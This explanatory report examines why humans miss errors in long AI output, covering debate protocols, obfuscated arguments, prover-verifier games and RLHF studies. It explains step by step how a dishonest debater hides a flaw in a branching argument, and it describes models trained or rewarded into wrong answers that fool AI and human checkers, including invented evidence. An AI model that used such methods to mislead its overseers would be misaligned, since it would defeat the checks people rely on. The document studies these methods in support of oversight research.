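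Timed readers improved from 40% in the first round to 58% in the last with the same 45-second limit, probably because they learned better ways to search. At an ordinary reading speed, 40 seconds is enough for about 4% of the text, but readers could do much better than that because the question gave them words to search for. Someone checking a report for an unknown error has no such clue, so a tight time limit may hurt their performance more than it did in this comparison.

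People wrote the texts and code in all of these experiments. AI-written work may be more repetitive or uniform in style than human work of the same length, and either could change how quickly people read it and how long they stay attentive.

### A proof too long to read

Some AI-written work is now too long for people to check in any realistic amount of time. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step.

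Reading 17 million lines at 200 lines an hour would take one person 85,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. That pace comes from ordinary program code and may be too fast for difficult mathematics. Reviewers working at that pace missed up to half of the code defects in Kemerer and Paulk's data, and a single false step can invalidate a proof.

A computer therefore checked the steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel tests each step against the basic rules of logic. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checking programs in case one had a fault. HeadTopics'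 *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two of these programs took about 28 minutes and just over 3 minutes. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the program still checks every step the same way.

This solution works only when every step can be written in a form that a computer can check, which rules out most reports, forecasts and legal arguments. It also does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought the proof was extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet.

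People still had to check that the proof proved the right statement. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in a file, but not that those definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean. The verifiers could check the proof against a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The verifiers used two separate comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026) and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

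In May 2025, somebody presented work on the Riemann hypothesis in Lean on a discussion forum for Lean users, and another user noticed that it contained placeholder definitions (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). One of them set the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, equal to zero everywhere. Lean would accept a valid proof about such a function, but the proof would establish nothing about prime numbers. A person who knew which line to read could see the problem from that line alone. The author replied that a later version had replaced the placeholders.

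## Branching arguments

In an argument with many branches, knowing which part to read is most of the work.

In an argument tree, a main claim such as "moving the factory will save money" rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, down to end points that a person can judge one at a time. A flaw can be in an end point or in a link, where the subclaims are all true but do not establish the claim above them.

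A reader with enough time can read a long document from start to finish, but a branching argument soon grows too large for that. If every claim rests on two others, ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 end points. A reader who always knew which branch led to the flaw would reach it after ten choices. Finding the flaw therefore depends on how well the reader, or an adviser, can choose where to look, which is hard when each step seems sound on its own.

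### The odds of reaching the flaw

Suppose a tree has N end points and exactly one is flawed. A reader checks b of them at random and notices the flaw with probability h on reaching it. The flawed end point is among those checked with probability b/N, so the chance of finding it is

P = hb/N

If a reader checks 20 of 1,024 end points, the chance of finding the error (P) is below 2%, even if the reader never overlooks anything. If the reader has a 60% chance of noticing the error when checking the end point that contains it (h), P is about 1.2%. A reader who never overlooks anything would have to check 512 end points to have an even chance of finding the error. For a reader who chooses at random, P is the same for a tree as for a list with the same number of items.

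A guide changes the reader's chance of reaching the flaw. In a debate, the opponent guides the judge by saying which part of the argument to examine. If the guide picks the faulty half with probability g at each of ten splits, the reader reaches the flaw with probability g¹⁰.

| Right choice at each split | Flaw reached after ten splits |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
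| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A guide who chooses correctly 90% of the time at each split reaches the flaw only about one time in three. The reader still has to recognise it, so if h is 60%, the overall chance of finding it is 21%. If the guide's mistakes are independent, three attempts would reach the flaw 72% of the time. But a guide who misunderstands a particular split will probably choose wrongly there on every attempt.

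### Sound arguments that fail

Checking every step removes the need for a guide, but false alarms then add up. Suppose a reviewer judges each step of a sound argument correctly 99% of the time, and a single objection is enough to reject the argument. A 30-step argument would then pass only 74% of the time, and a 100-step argument 37% of the time. For 95% of sound 30-step arguments to pass, the reviewer would have to judge each step correctly more than 99.8% of the time.

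False alarms can also make detection look better than it is. If one of the 30 steps is flawed and the reviewer notices that flaw 60% of the time, the reviewer will reject the argument 70% of the time, because in another 10% of cases they miss the flaw but mistakenly object to a sound step.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organisation Ought tested this kind of checking with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

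Each participant who judged the trees saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. At least four people judged each step. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. People who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. With the argument, the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. The counts below follow from Ought's published accuracy figures.

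| A step passes if | False claims rejected (of 25) | True claims rejected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest estimate is above 23% | 24 (96%) | 14 (58%) |
| The 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 17 (68%) | 12 (50%) |
| The median estimate is above 75% | 21 (84%) | 18 (75%) |

(For the middle rule, Ought's discussion counts nine false claims accepted, which would make 16 rejected, while its accuracy figures imply eight.)

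The first rule rejected nearly every false claim, but also more than half of the true ones (last column). Each tree received about 32 estimates in all, and under this rule a single very sceptical participant could get it rejected, much as in the 30-step example. The index d′ is about 1.5 for the first rule and no more than 0.5 for the other two. With so few trees, chance could explain the gaps between the columns in the last two rows. The researchers chose the first rule after seeing the data, because it gave the best results among rules that rarely accepted false claims, so it would probably do worse on new trees.

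Ought examined the errors under the middle rule. Its "false positives" are accepted false claims, or misses in this report's terms. In eight of the nine misses, participants failed to notice that key evidence was absent. Eight of the nine also contained steps too complex to judge easily.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both sound relevant, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

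Another false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters of text, but a rebuttal could contain only 200. Dividing the argument into steps had removed the context that exposed the error.

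Of the 12 true claims that were rejected, six had ambiguous or indirect evidence, as when a critic conveys admiration over a whole paragraph without ever stating it. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections.

The experiment provides little evidence about large trees, because the reviews were about a page long and the trees had at most a few steps. Ought's staff wrote the claims and were instructed to choose ones that suited trees of this shape. Splitting the argument into subclaims also had no clear advantage over showing people the main claim with a few quotations. Under the rule that performed best, chosen after the experiment, that simpler arrangement led to the rejection of 24 of 26 false claims and 16 of 25 true ones.

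### Debates about physics

Ought's participants had to judge every step, whereas *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which the debaters chose which part of the argument to pursue. The project tested debate, which Christiano had helped propose two years earlier, with human debaters and judges on physics problems.

Workers from an online recruitment site often judged carelessly, so the team added a screening test. To pass, workers had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected judges who were attentive but did not know enough physics to settle the debates themselves.

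The team kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. Some gave evasive answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team then required both sides to state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Others made an ambiguous statement early and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement had to explain what it meant. Debaters could also argue over whether a set of true claims supported the answer.

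Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer, with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows, perhaps from a simpler calculation or long experience, that the conclusion is false and so some step must be wrong, but can at best reply that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

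### How to build an obfuscated argument

A small example from formal logic shows how the method works. Suppose F is false and a debater has to defend it. The debater picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these must be wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, the first is wrong. An opponent who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which one to attack.

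The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, with new statements that seem equally likely to be false, which gives four assertions with one error among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and the opponent can only report that each is about 99.9% likely to be true. This is the tree from the earlier arithmetic, with a 50% chance of choosing the correct branch at each split.

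Physics arguments in ordinary language are less tidy, but the method is similar. The debater looks for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say and be substantial enough to help the case. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

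Barnes and Christiano published three such trees, for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one, answering "yes" to two sub-questions is meant to establish that something speeds up. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only evident way to find it was to examine every claim.

The team compared these with trees for correct answers, which were also long and fragile. Two partly finished trees already had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement at an end point was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement, which the team thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

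### Prime factors of a very large number

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Fast tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater can run one and prove that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. Someone who could always tell would find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range, yet factoring numbers of this size is so hard that a widely used encryption system depends on it. Both debaters can therefore be certain that the argument contains an error without knowing where it is.

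The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each attacked by a debater who cannot point to a faulty step. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the honest proof means more than failing to find one in the other proof. They worried about subjects where an expert is suspicious because of a feeling, developed over many problems, that one approach is clean and another messy. A judge without that experience cannot check the feeling.

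### What the physics debates did not measure

Barnes and Christiano do not report how often judges reached the wrong verdict, or how often an expert who studied one of the trees found the error. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The finding that debaters can frequently build such arguments rests on the experience of a small team. Barnes has since suggested that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

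Researchers could use planted errors to measure g, on which the whole calculation depends. They could give physicists trees of different depths, each with one error in a known place, and ask at every split which half looked worse. A value of g near 50% would confirm the problem, while one near 99% would mean that it rarely matters in practice.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for the first debater to write out the entire argument, so that the opponent can point to any step and the judge checks only that one. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts that people cannot follow, and that a version with only human-checkable steps may be far too long to write out. To save work, the debater could expand only the disputed parts, but then the opponent has to know which part to dispute.

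The same essay suggests a test that resembles planting an error. The second debater invents a problem similar to the disputed one, with a secret solution, and challenges the first to solve it. In the RSA case, the second debater could multiply two known primes and ask where the factors lie. If the first debater cannot answer, that debater has no basis for claiming to know that RSA-2048 has no factor in a given range. The essay presents this test as work in progress that succeeds for only some kinds of problem.

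Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the current version. It proceeds as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. A second AI, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims.
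3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover scores by exposing inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the answer implied by its new probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains points if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses points if they differ in the opposite direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses, and later rounds are worth more.

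Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument. Under the older rules, the second debater would have had to name the false subclaim and would usually have failed.

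### What the mathematics guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a fixed minimum reward, however the estimator behaves, if the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward according to how often it answers correctly. If training finds the best strategies for both sides, the prover should therefore answer almost all questions correctly.

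This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, which limits the method to a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because its construction uses the correct answers. Training would have to find one by other means.

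An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

### Arguments that depend on every step

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs all 30 of its steps has a ρ of 30, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 30% chance of being wrong.

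Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the difference with a claim that most papers in a field support some assumption. Suppose the field has 99 papers and the prover asserts that 66 of them support the assumption. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 assertions must also be false. A checker who examined ten of the 66 at random would come across at least one false assertion about 96% of the time. Here ρ is about 4, because roughly one assertion in four is false.

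If the prover asserts that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false assertion is enough to overturn the majority. Ten random checks would find it only 20% of the time, and ρ is 50. Both claims rest on a set of papers, but a checker has to read nearly all of them to test this claim, while a small sample is enough to test the first.

Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments, whether or not they are sound. This reduces missed errors but causes more false alarms. Mathematical proofs are among the arguments it rejects, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts by computer in Lean and using debate for the rest.

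In a forum discussion of the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from the 2020 physics debates. A judge could avoid deception by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was hard to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, like the honest physics trees. Another participant objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate from step to step.

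Irving replied to some of the questions by listing what the method needs. The argument must be stable and compact, and the prover must know the answers to its own subclaims. The two AIs must also have similar knowledge, as they would if they were copies of one model. If the prover knows more, it may be able to hide an error that the estimator has no reason to doubt.

The human who judges the end of the debate is another weak point. If people consistently misjudge some kind of statement, a prover could steer the debate towards such statements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

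Stability is also hard to establish outside a formal example. Ten studies that share a faulty dataset look like ten independent pieces of evidence, but the fault undermines all of them, and a judge may not know that they share it.

### How many human judgments are enough

Li and colleagues also designed a simpler protocol. The second debater either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case the first debater loses, or picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters to the conclusion. The chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1 in ρ at each level, so the chance of exposing a false answer over d levels is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and four levels, that is 1 in 256, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate several hundred times to be confident. A full search of four levels, with 99 subclaims at each level, would involve about 96 million end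 points.

This protocol removes two weaknesses of the earlier one. Its guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The second debater only has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about an end point is to ask for a human judgment on it. In the tree with ten two-way splits, where every end point has to be true, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 1,024. Twenty judgments give an advantage of less than 2% over guessing, however cleverly the checker chooses them. The formula hb/N therefore applies to careful checkers as well as to careless readers who pick steps at random. To beat it, a guide needs knowledge of the subject that does not come from checking the steps one by one.

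A result from earlier in the year sounds much more hopeful. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge has to read around 20 bits (yes-or-no symbols) of a debate about a question that depends on a million bits of input.

In the main method, the first debater writes out every step of a calculation and the second points to one that is wrong. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The last three are the step's result and its two inputs, which the judge compares, and the rest give the step's location. A calculation with a million steps takes about 23 bits, and one with a trillion steps about 43. The paper's figure of 20 is a minimum for an input of that size, and harder problems can need more.

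Twenty random checks would find under 2% of the flaws in a tree with 1,024 end points, yet here a judge needs only about 20 bits for a calculation a thousand times larger. This is because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so the second debater always knows which step is wrong, like a guide in the table that is right 100% of the time. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048, and obfuscated arguments would not exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the judge never makes a mistake about the step in question. They leave open how many bits a judge would need when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether real language models would come close to these numbers.

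### Tests of the new protocols

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about the long stories in QuALITY, the question set from the earlier debate experiments. They trained the estimator to make its probabilities as accurate as possible and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. Larger AI models replaced the human judge.

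The training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models either learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without ordinary training ever reaching the honest strategy. The worry is reasonable because the proof does not give a practical way to build the estimator. But they used small models, starting with one of about a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability before training. Models that weak may be unable to play the game well under any training method, so the result is poor evidence about stronger ones.

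No published experiment appears to have tested prover-estimator debate, or the later version by Li and colleagues, with human judges, or measured whether the number of judgments people need grows as slowly as the theory of unlimited debaters predicts. In the forum discussion, Irving hoped for more experiments with people and sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

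## Errors shaped to escape notice

An error can also be hard to find because a person was told to hide it, or because developers trained a model to write wrong answers that a checker accepts. Developers may also make a model's wrong answers more convincing without meaning to deceive anyone, by training it only to win people's approval. This last case matters most in practice, because developers train ordinary AI products partly on people's ratings.

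In several of the experiments above, people tried to hide errors. For example, contractors planted bugs that an AI critic had missed at least once, consultants defended false answers, and debaters built obfuscated arguments. But reviewers never saw both a careless and a well-hidden version of the same mistake, so nobody can tell how much harder the hiding made the errors to find. Researchers can make a similar comparison with a trained model by saving copies from different stages of training and measuring how often people catch each copy's mistakes.

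### Training a model to fool a checker

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted a model to write solutions that people could check easily. As part of the method, they also trained it to write wrong solutions that look right. They used school mathematics problems, because a program can tell whether the final answer is correct. The model that wrote the solutions was called the prover. A much smaller model, the verifier, read each solution and scored how likely it was to be correct. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train. Each round of training had three steps:

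1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. The prover received problems along with a role, "helpful" or "sneaky", chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. The team added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, returned both models to their starting state and began the next round.

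A mistake that fooled one verifier would usually not fool the next, so the sneaky prover had to find new ones. The number of training steps it needed, a direct measure of adversarial effort, rose over the rounds. It also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, separately trained sneaky provers could not defeat it after the first round, even with 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, some kept defeating it for several rounds.

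The mistakes also became less obvious. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 gave 5 times 9 as 36. One from round 3 had Shawna five times as old as Aliya, but its calculations after that were correct. A reader can spot the first mistake from the arithmetic alone but has to go back to the problem to spot the second. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion stayed clearly flawed in every round, while the average rating rose.

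### What people noticed in 45 seconds

The main human test used the helpful prover's solutions, not the sneaky ones. The helpful prover had been trying to get the answer right, so the incorrect solutions contained natural errors. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether each solution was valid within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper, and told them in the instructions that this might not be enough time to read everything. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and the team collected 15,983 verdicts.

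The contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as its solutions from before training, although it now solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracy for each round but don't give the values. Each point combines verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions, so the plot shows neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The team excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. In each round, it also excluded about a third of the problems because a model's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

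People judged the sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot test, in which 10 contractors had one minute per solution. They labelled a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but the share fell from round to round. Almost all the sneaky solutions were wrong, so this share is close to a detection rate. The paper plots the results without giving exact values.

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. If the contractors improved with practice, the sneaky solutions became even harder to catch than the plot shows. If they got tired or bored, that may explain some or all of the decline. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning. With only 10 people and a confounded design, the pilot is weak evidence that mistakes shaped to fool a small AI checker also become harder for people to notice.

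### Correct answers that are hard to check

In the same study, Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions can become harder to check even when nobody is trying to fool anyone. They trained another copy of the prover, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

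The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from before training. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a check is most useful. This result comes from the main test with 75 contractors, so it is much more reliable than the result for sneaky solutions.

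Training for correct answers did not reward clear writing, and the solutions became less clear. Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much. Kirchner and colleagues called this smaller gain a "legibility tax" and suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea by first training a solver only to be correct, then training a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

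### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF, with no sneaky role, would also make a model's mistakes harder to catch. Developers who use RLHF usually collect a set of human ratings, train a second model to imitate them, and use this *reward model* to score answers during training, rather than asking a person to rate every answer.

Wen and colleagues took their questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset and used one right and one wrong answer for each. They trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, against two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgments of arguments about these texts from Khan and colleagues' debate experiment. The other was general and imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models.

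The team did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing those tests correlated with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the reviewers' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

The readers were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They had 3 minutes and saw the question, the whole text, both possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. The programmers were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had 10 minutes and could run each program on their own test cases. The team started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, then used a training phase to drop those who did badly, agreed blindly with the model, cheated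 or were careless.

Reviewers rated their confidence that the model was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance. "Not sure" counted as a rejection, so the detection rates below include some reviewers who were undecided. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Detection rate, before and after training |
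|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

After training, readers rejected only about a third of the wrong answers, when guessing at random would have rejected half. With the task-specific reward model, 58.5% of their verdicts on all answers, right and wrong, were mistaken, which is also worse than chance.

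Each row seems to be based on about 100 wrong answers, so each rate is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points, but the falls are larger than that. Between 71% and 76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes with the trained model, though the result for the programmers is only just statistically significant. People tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used their full 3 minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

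People became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and greater leniency (a change of threshold, in signal detection theory) cannot alone explain the results. Leniency alone would have led them to accept more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed, so almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The same was true of questions with the general reward model, where approvals rose by 9.4 points and mistakes by 7.4. With the task-specific reward model, approvals rose by 6 points and mistakes by 15.6, so readers must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

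The reviewers' comments suggest some reasons why. After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and readers found its evidence more convincing even when the model had invented it. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests the reviewers wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for correctness, and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, the explanations were unconvincing and people often answered that they were not sure. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that rewarding only correct answers does not improve the explanations. But on programs, people's confidence became a better predictor of whether a program worked, possibly because they could run it instead of relying on an explanation.

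### A flaw in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) found serious problems in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. The most important ones affected the reading questions.

The training program cut off each text after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened texts, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore had to guess most of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, that model learned to give the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions.

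The reward models had even less information. Their input included the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the text. They could reward arguments that sounded good, but they could reward correct answers only by picking up hints in the wording. Training a model on these rewards therefore encourages persuasion much more than accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the training for the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, had the model reason before it answered, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

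Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model with the old problems put back. Its accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that the missing text had prevented the original model from improving. But its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas accuracy did fall when they repeated the original training. That decline must have depended partly on something else, such as the older model. They therefore go too far in their summary when they attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text.

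Jiaxin Wen, first author on the original paper, told them that the reward model was not given the text because the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had not been given it either. The original team also argued that shortened texts and limited information were realistic, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article.

This argument has some merit, because many real raters skim. But those judges had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent's reply, while the reward model had neither. A hurried rater can also look up at least part of an article. The argument about raters also does not explain why the model answering the questions should have so little of the text. The original paper mentions none of these restrictions and presents the training as standard practice.

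### What survives

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests, and their criticism does not change what people did in them. The readers had the whole text and still accepted 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, even though the model had usually seen too little of the text to know the answer. This is good evidence that a model can become much more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that 3 minutes with a long text is not enough to protect readers from wrong answers.

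The experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least for the reading questions, because the training rewarded persuasive arguments while making correct answers mostly a matter of luck. This was closer to Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky role than to normal product development, although nobody had intended it.

The corrected run shows that the model became more accurate, but it also leaves open whether the remaining wrong answers became harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would have to learn to fool the reward model before it could fool people this way, and they saw no sign of that. But a model can become more persuasive as it becomes more accurate, which may make its remaining mistakes harder to see.

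Before training, about 48 of every 100 answers were wrong and readers accepted 46.7% of those, so about 22 wrong answers got through. After the original training, about 50 were wrong and readers accepted 70.2%, so about 35 got through. After the corrected training, 28 would be wrong. If readers still accepted 70.2% of them, about 20 would get through, slightly fewer than before training, because better accuracy would roughly offset worse detection. But readers would still be much less likely to notice a given wrong answer than they were before training.

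The programming result is stronger, but it also has problems. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read. They did only small checks on this task and did not repeat the training. The reward came from two easy tests rather than human approval, so the result shows what happens when training rewards passing a shallow check. In 2026, many developers reward models for passing automated tests, so this finding may be at least as relevant as one about human ratings.

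Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models. They took this as a sign that tests on deliberate deception do not carry over to deception that arises by accident. The detector did fail on their models, but their conclusion now needs more caution because those models are not a clean example of deception arising by accident in normal training.

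### Other evidence on training for approval

Chandna and colleagues agree that training for approval can encourage a model to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has already happened in AI products trained on user feedback. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how large the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

Two other studies support the general claim but do not settle the size of the effect. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models that developers had adjusted, partly with human feedback, gave plausible but wrong answers much more often, and people frequently overlooked such errors on difficult questions. The study compared models that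 companies actually built, but it cannot separate the effect of human feedback from that of size and other changes.

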